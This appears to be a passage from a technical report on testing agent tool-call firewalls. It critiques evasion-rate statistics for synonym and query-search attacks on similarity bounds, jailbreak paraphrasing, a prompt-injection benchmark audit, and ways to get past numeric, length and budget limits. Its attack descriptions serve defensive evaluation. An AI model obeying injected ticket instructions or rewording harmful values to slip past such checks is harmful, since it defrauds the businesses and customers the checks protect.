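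If any of the remaining candidates change the label, the attack has succeeded, and TextFooler picks whichever of those keeps the sentence most similar to the original. Otherwise it keeps the candidate that lowers the classifier's confidence most and moves on to the next word.

This procedure needs a confidence score, and Praetor returns only "allow" or "block". A tester who runs the firewall could use the distance to the centroid as the score, but an outside attacker cannot see it. Dang does not explain how the test adapted TextFooler. If the program used the distances, the 18% measures the success of a better-informed attacker than the one in Dang's threat model, who has no access to the firewall's learned limits.

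Praetor blocked 82% of the 500 variants and accepted the other 90, an evasion rate of 18% with a 95% confidence interval from 14.7% to 21.6%. With another public encoder, all-mpnet-base-v2, the rate was 16.5%. That would be 82.5 of 500 variants, so the second run may have used a different number. The rate fell to 0.4% when exact lists replaced the similarity bounds on sensitive parameters, assuming the operator had listed every such parameter.

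Dang does not say which strings the variants came from, and the meaning of the 18% depends on them. Dang writes that the synonyms "remain inside" the boundary, which suggests that the bound accepted the original strings too. But then the synonym swaps would have moved 82% of the variants outside it, which is hard to reconcile with the low rate of task failures when Dang paraphrased harmless traces. If the original strings were outside the boundary, the swaps moved 18% of the variants inside, and the figure is an evasion rate in the ordinary sense. The original strings could also have been a mix of both kinds.

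The number of original strings matters for the confidence interval, which treats the 500 variants as independent. Variants of one string have similar embeddings and tend to pass or fail together, so they carry less information than the same number of unrelated texts. With $n$ variants in total, $m$ variants per string and a correlation of $\rho$ between the outcomes for one string, the effective sample size is

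$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

If the test used 50 strings with ten variants each and the correlation was 0.5, the 500 variants would give about as much information as 91 independent ones. The interval for the blocked share would then be roughly 74% to 90%.

### Whether synonym swaps keep the meaning

Dang describes TextFooler's synonyms as preserving meaning, but reports no check on whether the accepted variants would still have caused harm. Between 2019 and 2021, researchers argued about the quality of TextFooler's substitutions. Their studies concern classifiers of that period, mainly BERT, an early language model from Google, so they are not evidence about current firewalls. They do show how much judgments of the substitutions' quality depend on how the judges are asked.

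Jin and colleagues had people rate 100 texts altered by TextFooler from each of two datasets as similar to the original, ambiguous or dissimilar. With these ratings scored as 1, 0.5 and 0, the averages were 0.91 for film reviews and 0.86 for short sentence pairs. *Elephant in the Room* (2020) also used human evaluation and found that TextFooler was generally the best of the attacks compared. In one setting, its texts read slightly more fluently than the originals. But this comparison only ranks the attacks against each other, so the best one might still change the meaning often.

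Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020), in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, objected to asking people whether two texts are "similar", because they may say yes to any two that differ by only a few words. They instead asked people to rate whether the changes preserved the meaning, on a scale from 1 to 5, and set 4 ("Agree") as the threshold. Rewordings by the attack TextFooler averaged 3.28. In one review, it changed "riveting" to "baffling" and a "romantic ride" to a "sappy motorbike".

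A stricter version of TextFooler required a cosine similarity of at least 0.9 between the swapped words and 0.98 between the sentences, and it rejected any swap that introduced a grammatical error. The average ratings for meaning rose to about 4. Across five datasets, the attack's success rate fell from between 85% and 95% to between 5% and 15%, so most of its earlier successes had relied on swaps that people did not accept as faithful.

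Other researchers found similar problems. *AdvExpander* (2020) reports that people labelled only 71.5% of TextFooler's altered question pairs correctly, mostly because of poor synonyms such as "mechanised engineer" for "mechanical engineer". In *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification* (2021), Hauser, Meng and colleagues had people rate individual word swaps. On average, judges put only 22% of TextFooler's swaps above "Somewhat Agree" when they saw the words alone, and 24% with the surrounding text.

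To get from single swaps to whole texts, Hauser and colleagues counted a text as valid only if every swap in it was valid. If a share $v$ of swaps is valid and $p(i)$ is the share of successful attacks that change $i$ words, the estimated share of valid attacks is

$$\sum_i p(i)\,v^i$$

With $v = 0.24$, a text with two swaps has a 5.8% chance of being valid and a text with three has a 1.4% chance. Averaging over the attacks they collected, Hauser and colleagues estimated that about 4% of TextFooler's texts were valid. The method is strict because one poor synonym disqualifies a text even if its overall message is intact. It also assumes that swaps are independent. The researchers think the true share is probably lower, because people who see several changes at once are less likely to say the meaning has survived.

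Faithful synonym attacks are still possible. *Contrasting Human- and Machine-Generated Word-Level Adversarial Examples for Text Classification* (2021) found that people could write a substantial number of them by hand, with far fewer attempts than the algorithms needed. The human-written attacks read no more naturally than those of the best algorithms.

Besides judging whether a reworded attack keeps its meaning, a firewall test needs to check whether the attack still works, because the harm comes from its effect. If TextFooler swaps a word in a database query or an e-mail address, the attack will usually break, however close the synonym, but a fraudulent message to a customer would probably still work after several clumsy swaps. Jin and colleagues noticed a related problem in their own data. Changing "kid" to "girl" may leave a review just as positive, but it changes the correct answer when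 the task is to decide whether one sentence follows from another.

So some of the 500 variants may have been harmless by the time Praetor saw them. Leaving those out could move the evasion rate in either direction, as these invented cases show:

| Accepted variants still harmful | Blocked variants still harmful | Evasion rate among harmful variants |
|---|---|---|
| 90 of 90 | 410 of 410 | 18.0% |
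| 10 of 90 | 200 of 410 | 4.8% |
| 80 of 90 | 100 of 410 | 44.4% |

The rate falls to 4.8% if swaps tend to bring a text inside the boundary by removing what made it harmful. It rises to 44.4% if Praetor mostly blocked texts that the swaps had already made harmless. A tester would have to run the variants through the tool in a sandbox (a closed test environment) and check the results to see which is closer to the truth.

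### The query search and the spliced attacks

The 1.2% comes from an attacker who learns from the firewall's responses. Dang allowed the attacker 100 queries for each of 1,000 targets, and the firewall answered each query with "allow" or "block". The attacker first sent plausible values, such as the defaults in a tool's specification, to find out which tools the firewall permitted at each point. This recovered 88% of the permitted steps, including those that lead to every sensitive tool the agent has.

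The attacker then takes a harmful value and runs a genetic search, which makes random changes, keeps the promising results and changes those again. The search seldom found an acceptable wording, and only 12 of the 1,000 attacks succeeded end to end (1.2%, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.6% to 2.1%). The firewall returns the same plain "block" for a near miss and a hopeless attempt, so the search gets little information about which changes to keep.

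The number of queries left for the search after the mapping is unclear. Dang gives the budget as 100 queries per target, but also says the mapping used 100 queries at each point in the workflow, which would use up the budget at the first point.

The 18% and 1.2% rates are compatible because the tests use different numerators and denominators. The synonym test is scored per variant and checks only whether each variant gets past the bound. The search is scored per target, and a target counts as an evasion only if the attacker completes the harmful action. Dang also attributes the gap to the starting points, since only the search begins with harmful values far from the boundary.

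An evasion rate can change a lot depending on whether it counts variants or values. If each variant had an independent 18% chance of passing, an attacker who tried ten variants of the same value would get at least one through 86% of the time (1 − 0.82¹⁰). The real figure would be lower, because variants of the same value tend to pass or fail together, but it would still differ from 18%.

The attacker succeeded 0.3% of the time after obtaining half of the harmless traces, and 0.8% of the time after obtaining 90% of them. These are end-to-end rates too, so they can be compared with the 1.2%.

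The spliced attacks show how a denominator can change the strength of a result. Only 14 of the 1,000 tested the bounds on text parameters, and the upper limit of 23.2% comes from that small number. If each attack had a probability $p$ of getting past the bounds, the chance of 14 failures in a row would be $(1-p)^{14}$. The 95% interval ends where that chance drops to 2.5%:

$$(1-p)^{14} = 0.025 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx 0.232$$

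The bounds could therefore be letting through almost a quarter of such attacks and still have produced this result by luck. To bring the upper limit on the evasion rate down to 1%, they would have to stop about 367 attacks in a row.

For the firewall as a whole, zero of 1,000 attacks got through, which puts the upper limit on the evasion rate at about 0.4%. This is much stronger evidence, but it is mostly about the map of permitted steps, which stopped the other 986.

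### What the 0.98 block rate refers to

Dang also reports a block rate of about 0.98 for the query search and uses it to argue that an attacker would need an impractical number of attempts. The argument rests on a formula for the number of harmful values an attacker can expect to get accepted. Here $Q$ is the number of queries and $\delta$ is the probability that the firewall rejects a harmful value:

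$$Q(1-\delta)$$

In this formula, $\delta$ is a rate per query. With $Q = 100$ and $\delta = 0.98$, the attacker would get an average of two values accepted per target. If the queries were independent, at least one would pass for 87% of targets (1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰), but the measured success rate was 1.2%.

Dang's account of the experiment defines the number differently, as the mean block rate over the 1,000 trials, where each trial is a whole search against one target. Since 988 of the 1,000 searches failed, the block rate per trial is 0.988, close to the reported figure. The block rate per query would be about 0.9999, with one value accepted in roughly 8,300 queries.

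The 0.98 is most likely a rate per trial, in which case it does not belong in the formula. If it were a rate per query, and every search spent all 100 queries on harmful values, then 2% of the 100,000 queries, or 2,000, would have been accepted. Even if the acceptances were bunched together in a few searches, the 12 successful searches could account for at most 1,200 of them. The other 800 would have to come from failed searches, as values that passed the bound but did no harm. Random edits could produce such values, but Dang says that the failed searches ran out of queries without finding a wording that passed. The measured 1.2% holds whether 0.98 is a rate per trial or per query.

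### One stage and the whole system

Praetor's tests don't follow one set of attacks through every stage. *GuardrailAgent* (Chang, Chu and colleagues, 2026) does this for a defence that detects jailbreaks, which are prompts written to make a model produce content it should refuse. The system first compares a prompt with about 2,400 known jailbreak prompts and blocks it if it is too similar. Like DonkeyRail, it flags high similarity, whereas Praetor's bound flags low similarity. GuardrailAgent then checks whether the prompt matches known attack strategies, which it has summarised from 30 research papers.

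Chang and colleagues took 1,440 jailbreak prompts aimed at ChatGLM3-6B, a model they chose partly for its weak built-in protection. GPT-4o-mini replaced words in each prompt with synonyms for up to 20 rounds, stopping as soon as the prompt's similarity fell below the first check's threshold.

| How far the prompt got | Prompts | Share of all 1,440 | Share of the row above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Past the similarity check | 232 | 16.1% | – |
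| Past the strategy check as well | 48 | 3.3% | 20.7% |
| Produced a jailbreak | 20 | 1.4% | 41.7% |

The similarity check's evasion rate is more than eleven times the attack's success rate. Both numbers are correct, but someone who wanted to use the similarity check on its own would need its evasion rate, 16.1%. Chang and colleagues do not report the 20.7% that someone would need to reuse the strategy check. They give the 48 prompts only as 3.3% of the original 1,440.

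The paraphrased prompts did worse than the originals, of which 6.9% got past both input checks and 4.9% produced a jailbreak. Chang and colleagues suggest that rewording a prompt to look unfamiliar may also remove what made it work. This could explain why fewer paraphrases succeeded once they reached the model. It is a weaker explanation for why the input checks caught more of them, since a prompt with fewer recognisable features should be harder to catch.

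The fall from 4.9% to 1.4% is also less reassuring than it looks, because an attacker can still use the original wording. Someone who tried both versions of each prompt would succeed on at least 4.9% of prompts. The paraphrasing program had no feedback from the strategy check, so the 3.3% doesn't measure how well that check would withstand rewording designed to evade it.

### Tests that count the wrong thing

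A staged count is still useless if the attacks never reached the agent or the scoring was wrong. *Silent Failures in Agentic Security Evaluation* (Shaw, 2026) audits a benchmark for indirect prompt injection and finds both faults. The test software placed the attacker's text in the agent's environment only if a description field matched one of four fixed phrases; otherwise, it ran the scenario without the text and raised no error. It failed to deliver 39 of the 43 attacks this way but counted all 43 as attempts.

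The benchmark also counted an attack as successful whenever the agent used the tool the attacker wanted, whatever values were in the call. In the shop, a ticket might contain a hidden order to refund 4,000. An agent that ignores the order and correctly refunds 35 has still called `issue_refund`, so this scoring would record a successful attack. When Shaw scored the same 258 recorded runs by tool name alone, 21.7% of the attacks counted as successful. When the scoring also considered the values, only 1.2% did. This error invalidates a test of parameter bounds, because the bounds are meant to control the values.

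Together, these faults can change the verdict on a model. The original benchmark reported an attack success rate of 62.8% for llama3.1:8b, a small open model. In Shaw's corrected version, none of the 43 attacks succeeded. The model read the injected text in 41 of them but didn't follow it.

A model can also look safe because it cannot use tools. Another small model, qwen2.5-coder:7b, failed all ten simple tool-use tasks because it wrote ordinary text instead of tool calls. No injection could make it send an e-mail, so Shaw lists its security as unmeasurable.

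Shaw's replacement software makes these mistakes hard to repeat. Each scenario gives the exact location of the injected text, such as a file, and the run stops if that location doesn't exist. The software also checks in advance that the user's task will lead the agent to read the text and that the attack uses a tool the agent has. An attack counts as successful only if a single call uses the right tool with the right values, such as an e-mail to the attacker's address. Queries run on a real database, so a destructive one has a visible result. The software saves a full record of every run.

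It also helps to run the attacks with the defence switched off, as Dang's main tests do. Praetor stopped 42% of the multi-step data-theft attempts in the customer-service workflow, 28% in the database workflow and 15% in the operating-system workflow because the last tool was not in its vocabulary. If the agents themselves had lacked those tools, the attacks could never have worked, and blocking them would not be evidence that Praetor works. But in that case, at most about 72% of the attacks, on average, could have succeeded without a firewall, and 89.5% did. The agents must therefore have had at least some of these tools, which were missing only from the harmless recordings. The synonym test has no such comparison, so we don't know how many of its 500 variants would have done harm with the bound switched off.

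### Fixed attacks and attackers who adapt

Even a valid test covers only the attacks in it. Shaw distinguishes static attackers, who don't know which defence they face, from adaptive ones, who write their attacks to get round a defence they know. A fixed collection of attacks tests a defence against static attackers. Shaw cites earlier work in which adaptive attacks broke eight defences against prompt injection, with success rates above 50%. Shaw therefore concludes from llama3.1:8b's 0% result only that the reported vulnerability disappears in a valid test, not that the model is safe.

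This matters more for security than for ordinary quality control. Customers don't choose their words to defeat the bound on `reason`, so a fixed sample of past tickets is a fair guide to how the bound will handle their future tickets. But an attacker who finds one wording that gets past the bound can use it every time.

Praetor's query search is adaptive, which makes it better evidence than a fixed list, but 100 queries is a small number. When Jin and colleagues attacked BERT, TextFooler used an average of 166 queries for film reviews of about 20 words and 827 for longer business reviews, even with access to confidence scores. Dang argues that practical rate limits would limit an attacker to 500 queries, but tested only 100. If each further 100 queries had the same 1.2% chance of success as the first 100, 500 queries would succeed against 5.9% of targets. The figure could be lower if the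 remaining targets are harder, or higher if the search improves with more queries.

Small test sets also make it hard to tell which of two defences is better. Shaw calculates that a test needs 62 attacks per defence to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in attack success from 60% to 35%. The audited benchmark had 43. A smaller difference, such as that between the 18% and 16.5% Dang reports for the two encoders, would take about 10,000 independent variants per encoder to detect with the same reliability.

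### What a reported rate should state

A reader can interpret an evasion rate only with the following information:

- the number and origin of the starting values, and how many of them the bound accepted before any rewording
- how the tester made the variants, what feedback the program received and how many queries it could use
- how many accepted and blocked variants still had the harmful effect, and how the tester checked this
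- the raw counts per variant, per target and per completed attack, with intervals that allow for variants of the same value
- the results with the bound switched off
- how many harmless calls the bound blocked at the same setting, since a bound that blocks everything has an evasion rate of zero

A complete report for the shop could be short. The tester wrote 60 harmful refund reasons, and the bound accepted four unchanged. A program, named in the report, made ten variants of each of the other 56, using only the firewall's "allow" and "block" answers and at most 100 queries per reason. The bound accepted 50 of the 560 variants. With the bound switched off in a sandbox, 30 of those 50 misled the second agent, as did 300 of the 510 that the bound had blocked. The 30 harmful variants that the bound accepted came from eight of the 56 reasons. Two attacks succeeded with the whole firewall running.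 At the same setting, the bound blocked three of 200 ordinary refunds. The evasion rate is therefore 9.1% per harmful variant (30 of 330) and 14.3% per target (8 of 56), and the attack success rate is 3.6% (2 of 56).

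## Numeric limits and the ways wording reaches them

Rewording has no effect on a limit that compares a numeric argument with another number. If the shop's refund tool takes `amount` as a number and the firewall allows 19 to 420, the firewall blocks a refund of 4,000 however the ticket describes it. An injected ticket can still influence which number the model writes. A refund of 400 for a £35 kettle passes because the limit allows 400 for any order. A tighter limit, such as the price the customer paid, would fix this.

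Wording matters when the number is inside a text, when a model has to count something, when the unit is unclear, or when the limit applies to the length of a text. No published study seems to measure how often paraphrasing gets past numeric limits, though one may exist. The closest evidence comes from tests of how well models rank, count and convert numbers, but the error rates in those tests don't measure how often a limit is evaded.

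### Typed numbers and boundary tests

If the tool declares `amount` as text, then "420", "420.00" and "four hundred and twenty" are three different values. Many programming languages also compare text character by character, so "1000" counts as less than "420" because 1 comes before 4. The fix is to declare `amount` as a number, reject anything else, and pass the tool the same number that the firewall checked. If the payment system reads the original text instead, it may get a different number.

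To test a limit, the tester tries values close to it. Bhardwaj (2026), in *AgentAssay*, a framework for testing agents, defines a measure of how thoroughly a set of tests does this. A boundary consists of a parameter's name and the smallest and largest values the parameter can take. It counts as tested once at least one run has called the tool with a value at or near the boundary, within a chosen tolerance. With $\mathcal{B}$ for the set of all boundaries, boundary coverage is

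$$C_{\text{boundary}} = \frac{|\mathcal{B}_{\text{tested}}|}{|\mathcal{B}|}$$

A firewall needs a stricter version, because these boundaries are the ends of the parameter's range, not the firewall's limit. If the refund tool can pay anything from 0.01 to 10,000, a single refund of 0.01 could make `amount` count as tested even though no test has come near the limit of 420. One test near the limit isn't enough either, because a refund of 419 doesn't show whether the firewall blocks 421.

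The tests should therefore include the last value each limit allows and the first it forbids. For the shop these are 18.99, 19.00, 420.00 and 420.01, and the firewall should allow only the middle two. Testing the exact limit would also have exposed the mistake in the AWS example, where a rule meant to allow "$500 or less" blocks a refund of exactly $500.

### Numbers inside free text

Suppose a shop's agent sends apology e-mails that offer vouchers, and the shop honours whatever amount they offer. The firewall has a similarity bound on `body`, learned from e-mails that offered between 5 and 20 pounds. An e-mail that offers 200 pounds can differ from a recorded 20-pound offer by a single zero. The bound stops it only if that zero moves the embedding outside the radius.

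In *Revealing the Numeracy Gap*, Deng, Duan and colleagues (2025) tested whether embeddings preserve numeric detail. They used 1,000 synthetic finance items, each with a question and two possible answers. One question asks which stocks have a price-to-earnings ratio above 200, and its two answers are identical except that one gives a ratio of 220 and the other 180. An embedding model gets this item right if the answer with 220 is closer to the question by cosine similarity. Random guessing would score 50%.

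The researchers ran 13 models on this set and on 17 variants with other number formats:

| Models or format | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| All 13 models | 54% |
| Models built on large language models | 56% |
| Smaller encoders | 51% |
| Numbers such as 0.8, all models | 62% |
| Four-digit whole numbers, all models | 50% |

Praetor's encoder, all-MiniLM-L6-v2, was one of the 13 models. It scored between 49.0% and 52.5% in every format, which is close to guessing. A model trained further on financial text did no better overall than the original. Most models did slightly better with number words than with digits, but their accuracy was still low.

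These scores measure ranking, whereas a similarity bound depends on how far an embedding moves. Changing a number could move the embedding a long way but not towards the right answer, so the model would fail the test even though the bound might block the text. Deng and colleagues also measured the movement directly, using one of the larger models. They inserted each whole number from 1 to 1,000 into a sentence about a shareholding and compared the embeddings for neighbouring numbers. The similarities were close to 1, and closer than for the same numbers on their own.

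If Praetor's encoder behaves the same way, a bound with a slack of 0.05 would hardly distinguish a 20-pound voucher from a 21-pound one. Changing 20 to 200 could produce a larger difference in the encoder's output, but this experiment did not test that. Frias's audit gives some reason to doubt that the difference would be large enough to exceed the slack, since changed quantities were among the edits that the production check handled worst.

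The fix is to move the number out of the text and into a separate `voucher_amount` parameter of the e-mail tool, limited to a numeric interval. A fixed template can then insert the amount. The agent should not be able to add free text to that e-mail, because the text could contain a second offer. Scanning the text for digits would catch "200" but miss "two hundred".

One could test the boundary in the original design by sending the same e-mail with offers of 20 and 21 pounds, first in digits and then in words. If all four versions pass, the bound is not enforcing a limit of 20 pounds.

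### Numbers that a model has to count

Some limits apply to a number that still has to be worked out. The shop might let the agent e-mail at most 50 customers at once, and it might ask the model to state how many addresses it has supplied. The comparison with 50 is then exact, but it relies on the model's own count.

Ríos-García, Alampara and Jablonka (2026), in *Semantic Content Determines Algorithmic Performance*, found that a model's counting accuracy can depend on what it counts. They gave four models lists of addresses, chemicals, cities, people's names, phone numbers or symbols. The lists had up to 650 items, with a vertical bar between items and no duplicates. For each model, the researchers calculated the difference in accuracy between its best and worst category:

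| Model | Best category minus worst |
|---|---|
| o3 | 0.41 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.24 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.14 |
| Kimi K2 | 0.06 |

The paper's headline figure of over 40% therefore describes o3 alone. The smaller gaps may be due to chance. Each category had 80 lists, and even if a model were equally accurate in all six categories, chance could produce an average gap of up to about 0.14. The gap for o3 is far too large for chance to explain, and it barely changed when the prompt named the separator or when every item had tags around it. All four models date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may count better.

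The experiment shows that a count can depend on content that should be irrelevant, though it doesn't test paraphrase, because it varied the type of item and kept the wording of the question fixed. For every model, more than half of the incorrect counts were multiples of ten, which matters because people often set limits at round numbers. If a model miscounted 53 addresses as 50, they would get past the shop's limit.

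Ríos-García and colleagues also tested agents that had to submit a list and its item count to an interface. The interface compared the count with the list's actual length, and the instructions warned the agents about this check. The agents could run Python code and had up to five tool calls. They were more accurate than models counting unaided, but the gap between categories also grew, even though a short piece of code could have given the exact count every time.

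When an interface compares the model's stated count with the actual length of the list, a mismatch blocks the call, so a miscount can interrupt harmless work but doesn't let an oversized list through. Without that comparison, the limit would apply only to the number the model supplies. The simplest fix is for the firewall to count the entries itself and ignore the model's number. It should first check that each entry contains exactly one address, because entries with several addresses would make the count too low. A boundary test should submit a list of 50 addresses and a list of 51, each with a stated count of 50. Only the list of 50 should pass.

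### Units, currencies and ways of writing numbers

A limit of 420 means nothing until somebody fixes the currency. At round rates of 1.15 euros and 200 yen to the pound, the same number in `amount` can stand for very different refunds:

| Unit of `amount` | Value of 420 | Number equal to £420 |
|---|---|---|
| Pounds | £420 | 420 |
| Euros | £365 | 483 |
| Yen | £2.10 | 84,000 |
| Pence | £4.20 | 42,000 |

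Checking `currency` against an exact list doesn't solve this if the firewall checks `amount` and `currency` separately. Suppose the recordings include one legitimate refund of 8,000 yen, worth 40 pounds. With Praetor's 5% of slack, this refund raises the upper limit on `amount` to 8,400 and adds JPY to the list of currencies. The firewall would then accept a refund of 8,400 pounds, because 8,400 is within the limit and GBP is on the list.

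Wording matters because the model often has to work out the unit from the request. *ReflectPO* (2026) includes an example in which a user wants a budget equivalent to 20,000 renminbi, and the agent corrects the limit to 2,857.14 US dollars. Entering 20,000 as dollars would have made the budget seven times too large. This single successful correction doesn't show how often agents get such conversions wrong.

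*Fragile Thoughts* (2026) measured a related failure by giving models partly solved problems in which an intermediate result had been converted to another unit, such as 10,800 seconds instead of 180 minutes. Accuracy fell by about 9% on average. Claude Sonnet 4.5 corrected the unit in that example, but unit errors often carried through to the final answer unnoticed. The paper advises caution about the result because many of the questions didn't specify the answer's unit. *On Generalization across Measurement Systems* (2025) reports that models often struggled to state facts accurately in different currencies and units, although prompting them to reason through the conversion helped.

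Different ways of writing large numbers cause similar trouble. The marking rules for *FinRetrieval* (2026), a benchmark of financial questions, treat "13.359 million" and "13,359 thousand" as equal, but a program that read only the digits would treat one as a thousand times larger than the other. "1.250" usually means one and a quarter in Britain but one thousand two hundred and fifty in Germany. Embeddings don't remove these differences either, as Deng and colleagues found that models treated 8% and 0.08 differently.

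To fix the refund tool, the shop can make `amount` a whole number of the currency's smallest unit, require a currency from a fixed list, and set a separate limit for each currency. It could also convert every refund to pounds and keep one limit, as long as the firewall gets the exchange rate from a source the agent can't change. If a tool must accept amounts as text, the firewall has to convert them to a canonical form (a single standard way of writing each value) before comparing them with the limit.

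When each currency has its own limit, the boundary tests come in pairs. The firewall should allow 42,000 pence and block 42,001, and allow 84,000 yen and block 84,001. It should also block a refund with no currency. Where the tool accepts several spellings, the tester should try each one on both sides of the limit.

### Limits on text length

The length of a text is a number that rewording changes directly. "Kettle arrived with a cracked lid" has 33 characters. "The lid of the kettle was already cracked when the parcel arrived" has 65 and gives the same reason for the refund.

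*Causality Laundering* (Chinaei, 2026) describes a firewall that derives some of its length limits from the tool's own description. The firewall blocks any text value longer than 10,000 characters to guard against bulk data theft. It limits parameters whose names suggest free text, such as `note`, `comment` or `description`, to 100 characters. It limits optional text parameters to 50 characters because Chinaei considers them the most common route for stealing data.

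With these limits, the longer kettle sentence would pass as a required `comment` but fail in an optional field. The limit also depends on the name the developer gives the parameter. `reason` is not among Chinaei's examples of suspicious names, and if the firewall doesn't recognise it, a required `reason` could run to 10,000 characters.

A length limit restricts how much an attacker can send in one call, which makes it harder to steal a whole customer database. It has little effect on a short secret or instruction. A customer's name and card number fit into 50 characters, and an attacker can often shorten a longer text or spread it over several calls. The same firewall allows each tool 100 calls per session, so an attacker could still send 10,000 characters through a field limited to 100.

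Chinaei ran three attack scenarios against two versions of the firewall. The versions had the same length limits but differed in how they tracked where data came from. That comparison cannot show how much the limits contributed or how well they withstand rewording.

If the shop needs only a few refund reasons, it can replace the text with a code from an exact list, such as `DAMAGED` or `LATE`. If it needs free text, it can base the length limit on the longest text the task requires and treat it only as a limit on volume. The firewall and the tool should measure length in the same unit, since an accented letter or an emoji can be one character on the screen and several bytes in storage.

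For a limit of 100, the boundary test uses texts of exactly 100 and 101 characters, some with accented letters. It should also include a long and a short wording of the same harmless reason, to check whether customers who write at length get worse service.

### Limits per call and running totals

A limit of 420 per refund doesn't stop ten refunds of 400, because each one is within the limit. To catch them, the firewall needs a running total. Splitting a payment this way is not paraphrase, because the refunds are separate actions and each amount means what it appears to mean.

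If $S$ is the amount already refunded, $x$ the new refund and $B$ the budget, the firewall should allow the call only if

$$S + x \le B$$

as well as checking $x$ against the limit for a single refund. The total must cover the right set of calls. A budget that starts again with every conversation is little use if an attacker can open ten tickets, so the shop might keep totals per order, per customer and per day.

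*Persistent Billable State* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack in which a malicious tool returns a long text that the agent's software keeps in the conversation. The victim then pays for the model to process that text again at every later step. One of the paper's defences keeps a running total of the cost of the model calls and stops the session when the total exceeds a limit.

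Their defence allows the call that takes the total over the limit and blocks only later calls. In one set of constructed attacks with a limit of $0.10, the highest total was $0.105. An extra half a cent is tolerable, but the same rule would be costly for refunds. With a budget of 1,000 and 800 already paid, it would allow another 400 and block only the next refund. In the worst case, the shop would lose 1,420, the whole budget plus one maximum refund. The shop can avoid this because it knows the amount of a refund before paying it, whereas the full cost of a model call depends on how much the model writes.

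A fixed budget can also interrupt legitimate work. Zhang and colleagues ran 24 harmless workflows on one model, Mistral Small 4, with a fixed limit of $0.10, and 13 succeeded. When the budget could rise to $0.13 and then $0.16 as the agent reached milestones, 22 of the same workflows succeeded. The agent's software had to verify each milestone, so an unverified report of progress from the model or a tool couldn't release money. The comparison doesn't isolate the benefit of the milestones, since a fixed limit of $0.16 might have worked as well. A refund system could similarly raise the allowance when the warehouse scans the returned kettle, rather than when someone writes in a ticket that the customer has posted it.

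Zhang and colleagues propose a hierarchy of budget limits in which the service provider sets a ceiling for the account and the business operating the agent divides its budget among applications and workflows. Developers define what counts as progress, and users can set tighter limits for their own tasks. The tightest limit applies, and nobody can raise a limit set by someone above them.

When the budgets cover different sets of calls, the firewall has to compare what remains of each one. With $B_i$ for each budget and $S_i$ for the spending that counts towards it, a refund must satisfy

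$$x \le \min_i\,(B_i - S_i)$$

Suppose the payment provider allows the shop 20,000 pounds of refunds a day, the shop allows its agents 2,000 a day, and a manager allows 500 for one ticket. The agents have already refunded 1,800 today, 100 of it on this ticket. That leaves 18,200 under the provider's limit, 200 under the shop's and 400 under the manager's, so the firewall should block a refund of 300 even though it is within the manager's limit for the ticket.

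Refunds can also arrive at the same moment. Two refunds of 150 would each fit within the remaining 200, but together they exceed it. The firewall therefore has to reserve the money when it allows a call, before checking the next one, and release the reservation if the payment fails.

A boundary test for a running total needs a sequence of calls. The tester brings the total exactly to the budget, which the firewall should allow, and then requests one more penny, which it should block. The tester repeats this across two conversations and with two simultaneous requests. Bhardwaj's boundary coverage counts boundaries only for the parameters of individual tools, not running totals, so a test suite could reach 100% coverage without ever trying a second refund.

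## Bounds judged by a language model

A refund of 400 pounds for a 35-pound kettle falls within the shop's numeric range, and an e-mail containing a customer's order history can be right or wrong depending on who asked for it. To catch either mistake, a firewall has to compare the call with the request behind it. A judged bound does this by giving a language model the call and its context, which a fixed list can't take into account because it is the same for every request.

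The refund could be capped at the price of the order, but other calls have no such simple limit. If a customer writes that her sister is handling the claim and gives the sister's address, the right value of `to` depends on that sentence, which a language model can read.

The drawback is that the verdict may then depend on the sentence's wording. Most evidence on this comes from tests of guard models, or guards, which are language models that label a text or action as safe or unsafe.

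### What the judge reads

*ToolSafe* (2026) introduces TS-Guard, which receives the user's request, the history so far and the proposed call. TS-Guard assesses in turn whether the request is harmful, whether the call is linked to a third-party attack, and whether the call is safe.

*Can Benign Skills Induce Misaligned Behavior in LLM Agents?* (2026) gives its judge slightly different material: the original request, up to 20 earlier steps, all the parameter values, the tool's declared format and notes on the tool's effects. It withholds the agent's reasoning. If the judge fails or takes too long, the firewall blocks the call.

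The judge in *SafeHarness* (2026) can also answer "uncertain", which sends the call to another prompt that asks whether the user's intent or injected text caused the call. The earlier prompt includes only 500 characters of the task context, so a condition near the end of a long request may never reach the model.

*StepGuard* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026) placed a small guard between an agent and its tools and tested it against two sets of simulated attacks. One was AgentDojo, a public benchmark with banking, travel, messaging and office tasks. Averaged over both sets, the guard reduced the attack success rate by 77.3% relative to the unguarded agent and lowered the agent's score on its ordinary tasks by 2.8 points.

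### Fixed rules with and without a model

Son (2026), in *Governed MCP*, measured how much of the benefit rules could provide on their own in a firewall that checks calls made through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to tools. Five of the firewall's six layers are fixed rules that check the call's format, the agent's level of trust, the rate of calls, known injection phrases and compliance with 12 written policies. The remaining layer asks Qwen2.5-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model, whether the action is dangerous.

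The model doesn't write out an answer. The firewall reads the scores, called logits, that the model gives to the two possible answers, and subtracts one from the other:

$$s = \text{logit}(\text{Dangerous}) - \text{logit}(\text{Safe})$$

After correcting for the model's general leaning towards one answer, it converts $s$ into a confidence between 0 and 1:

$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-s}}$$

The firewall blocks the call if $p$ exceeds 0.90, which corresponds to $s$ above about 2.2. If $p$ is between 0.70 and 0.90, it logs a warning but lets the call through. The check takes about 0.36 seconds, while the rest of the pipeline takes 11 microseconds.

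Son tested the firewall on 101 calls, 37 of them dangerous, and then removed layers:

| Layers in use | Dangerous calls blocked (of 37) | Benign calls blocked (of 64) | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All six | 30 | 9 | 0.789 |
| No injection-phrase filter | 31 | 9 | 0.805 |
| No model | 10 | 9 | 0.357 |
| Neither | 9 | 9 | 0.327 |

F1 combines missed attacks and false alarms in one number. It is twice the number of dangerous calls blocked, divided by the sum of that doubled count, the misses and the false alarms. For the full firewall, this gives 60/(60 + 7 + 9) = 0.789. Son doesn't list the false alarms for the two configurations without a model, but their F1 scores imply nine in each.

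The model caught 20 more dangerous calls without adding any false alarms. All nine false alarms seem to come from the fixed rules. Removing the phrase filter raised catches from 30 to 31, which can't happen if each layer can only add blocks. Something else must have differed between those two runs, though a difference of one call is small compared with 20.

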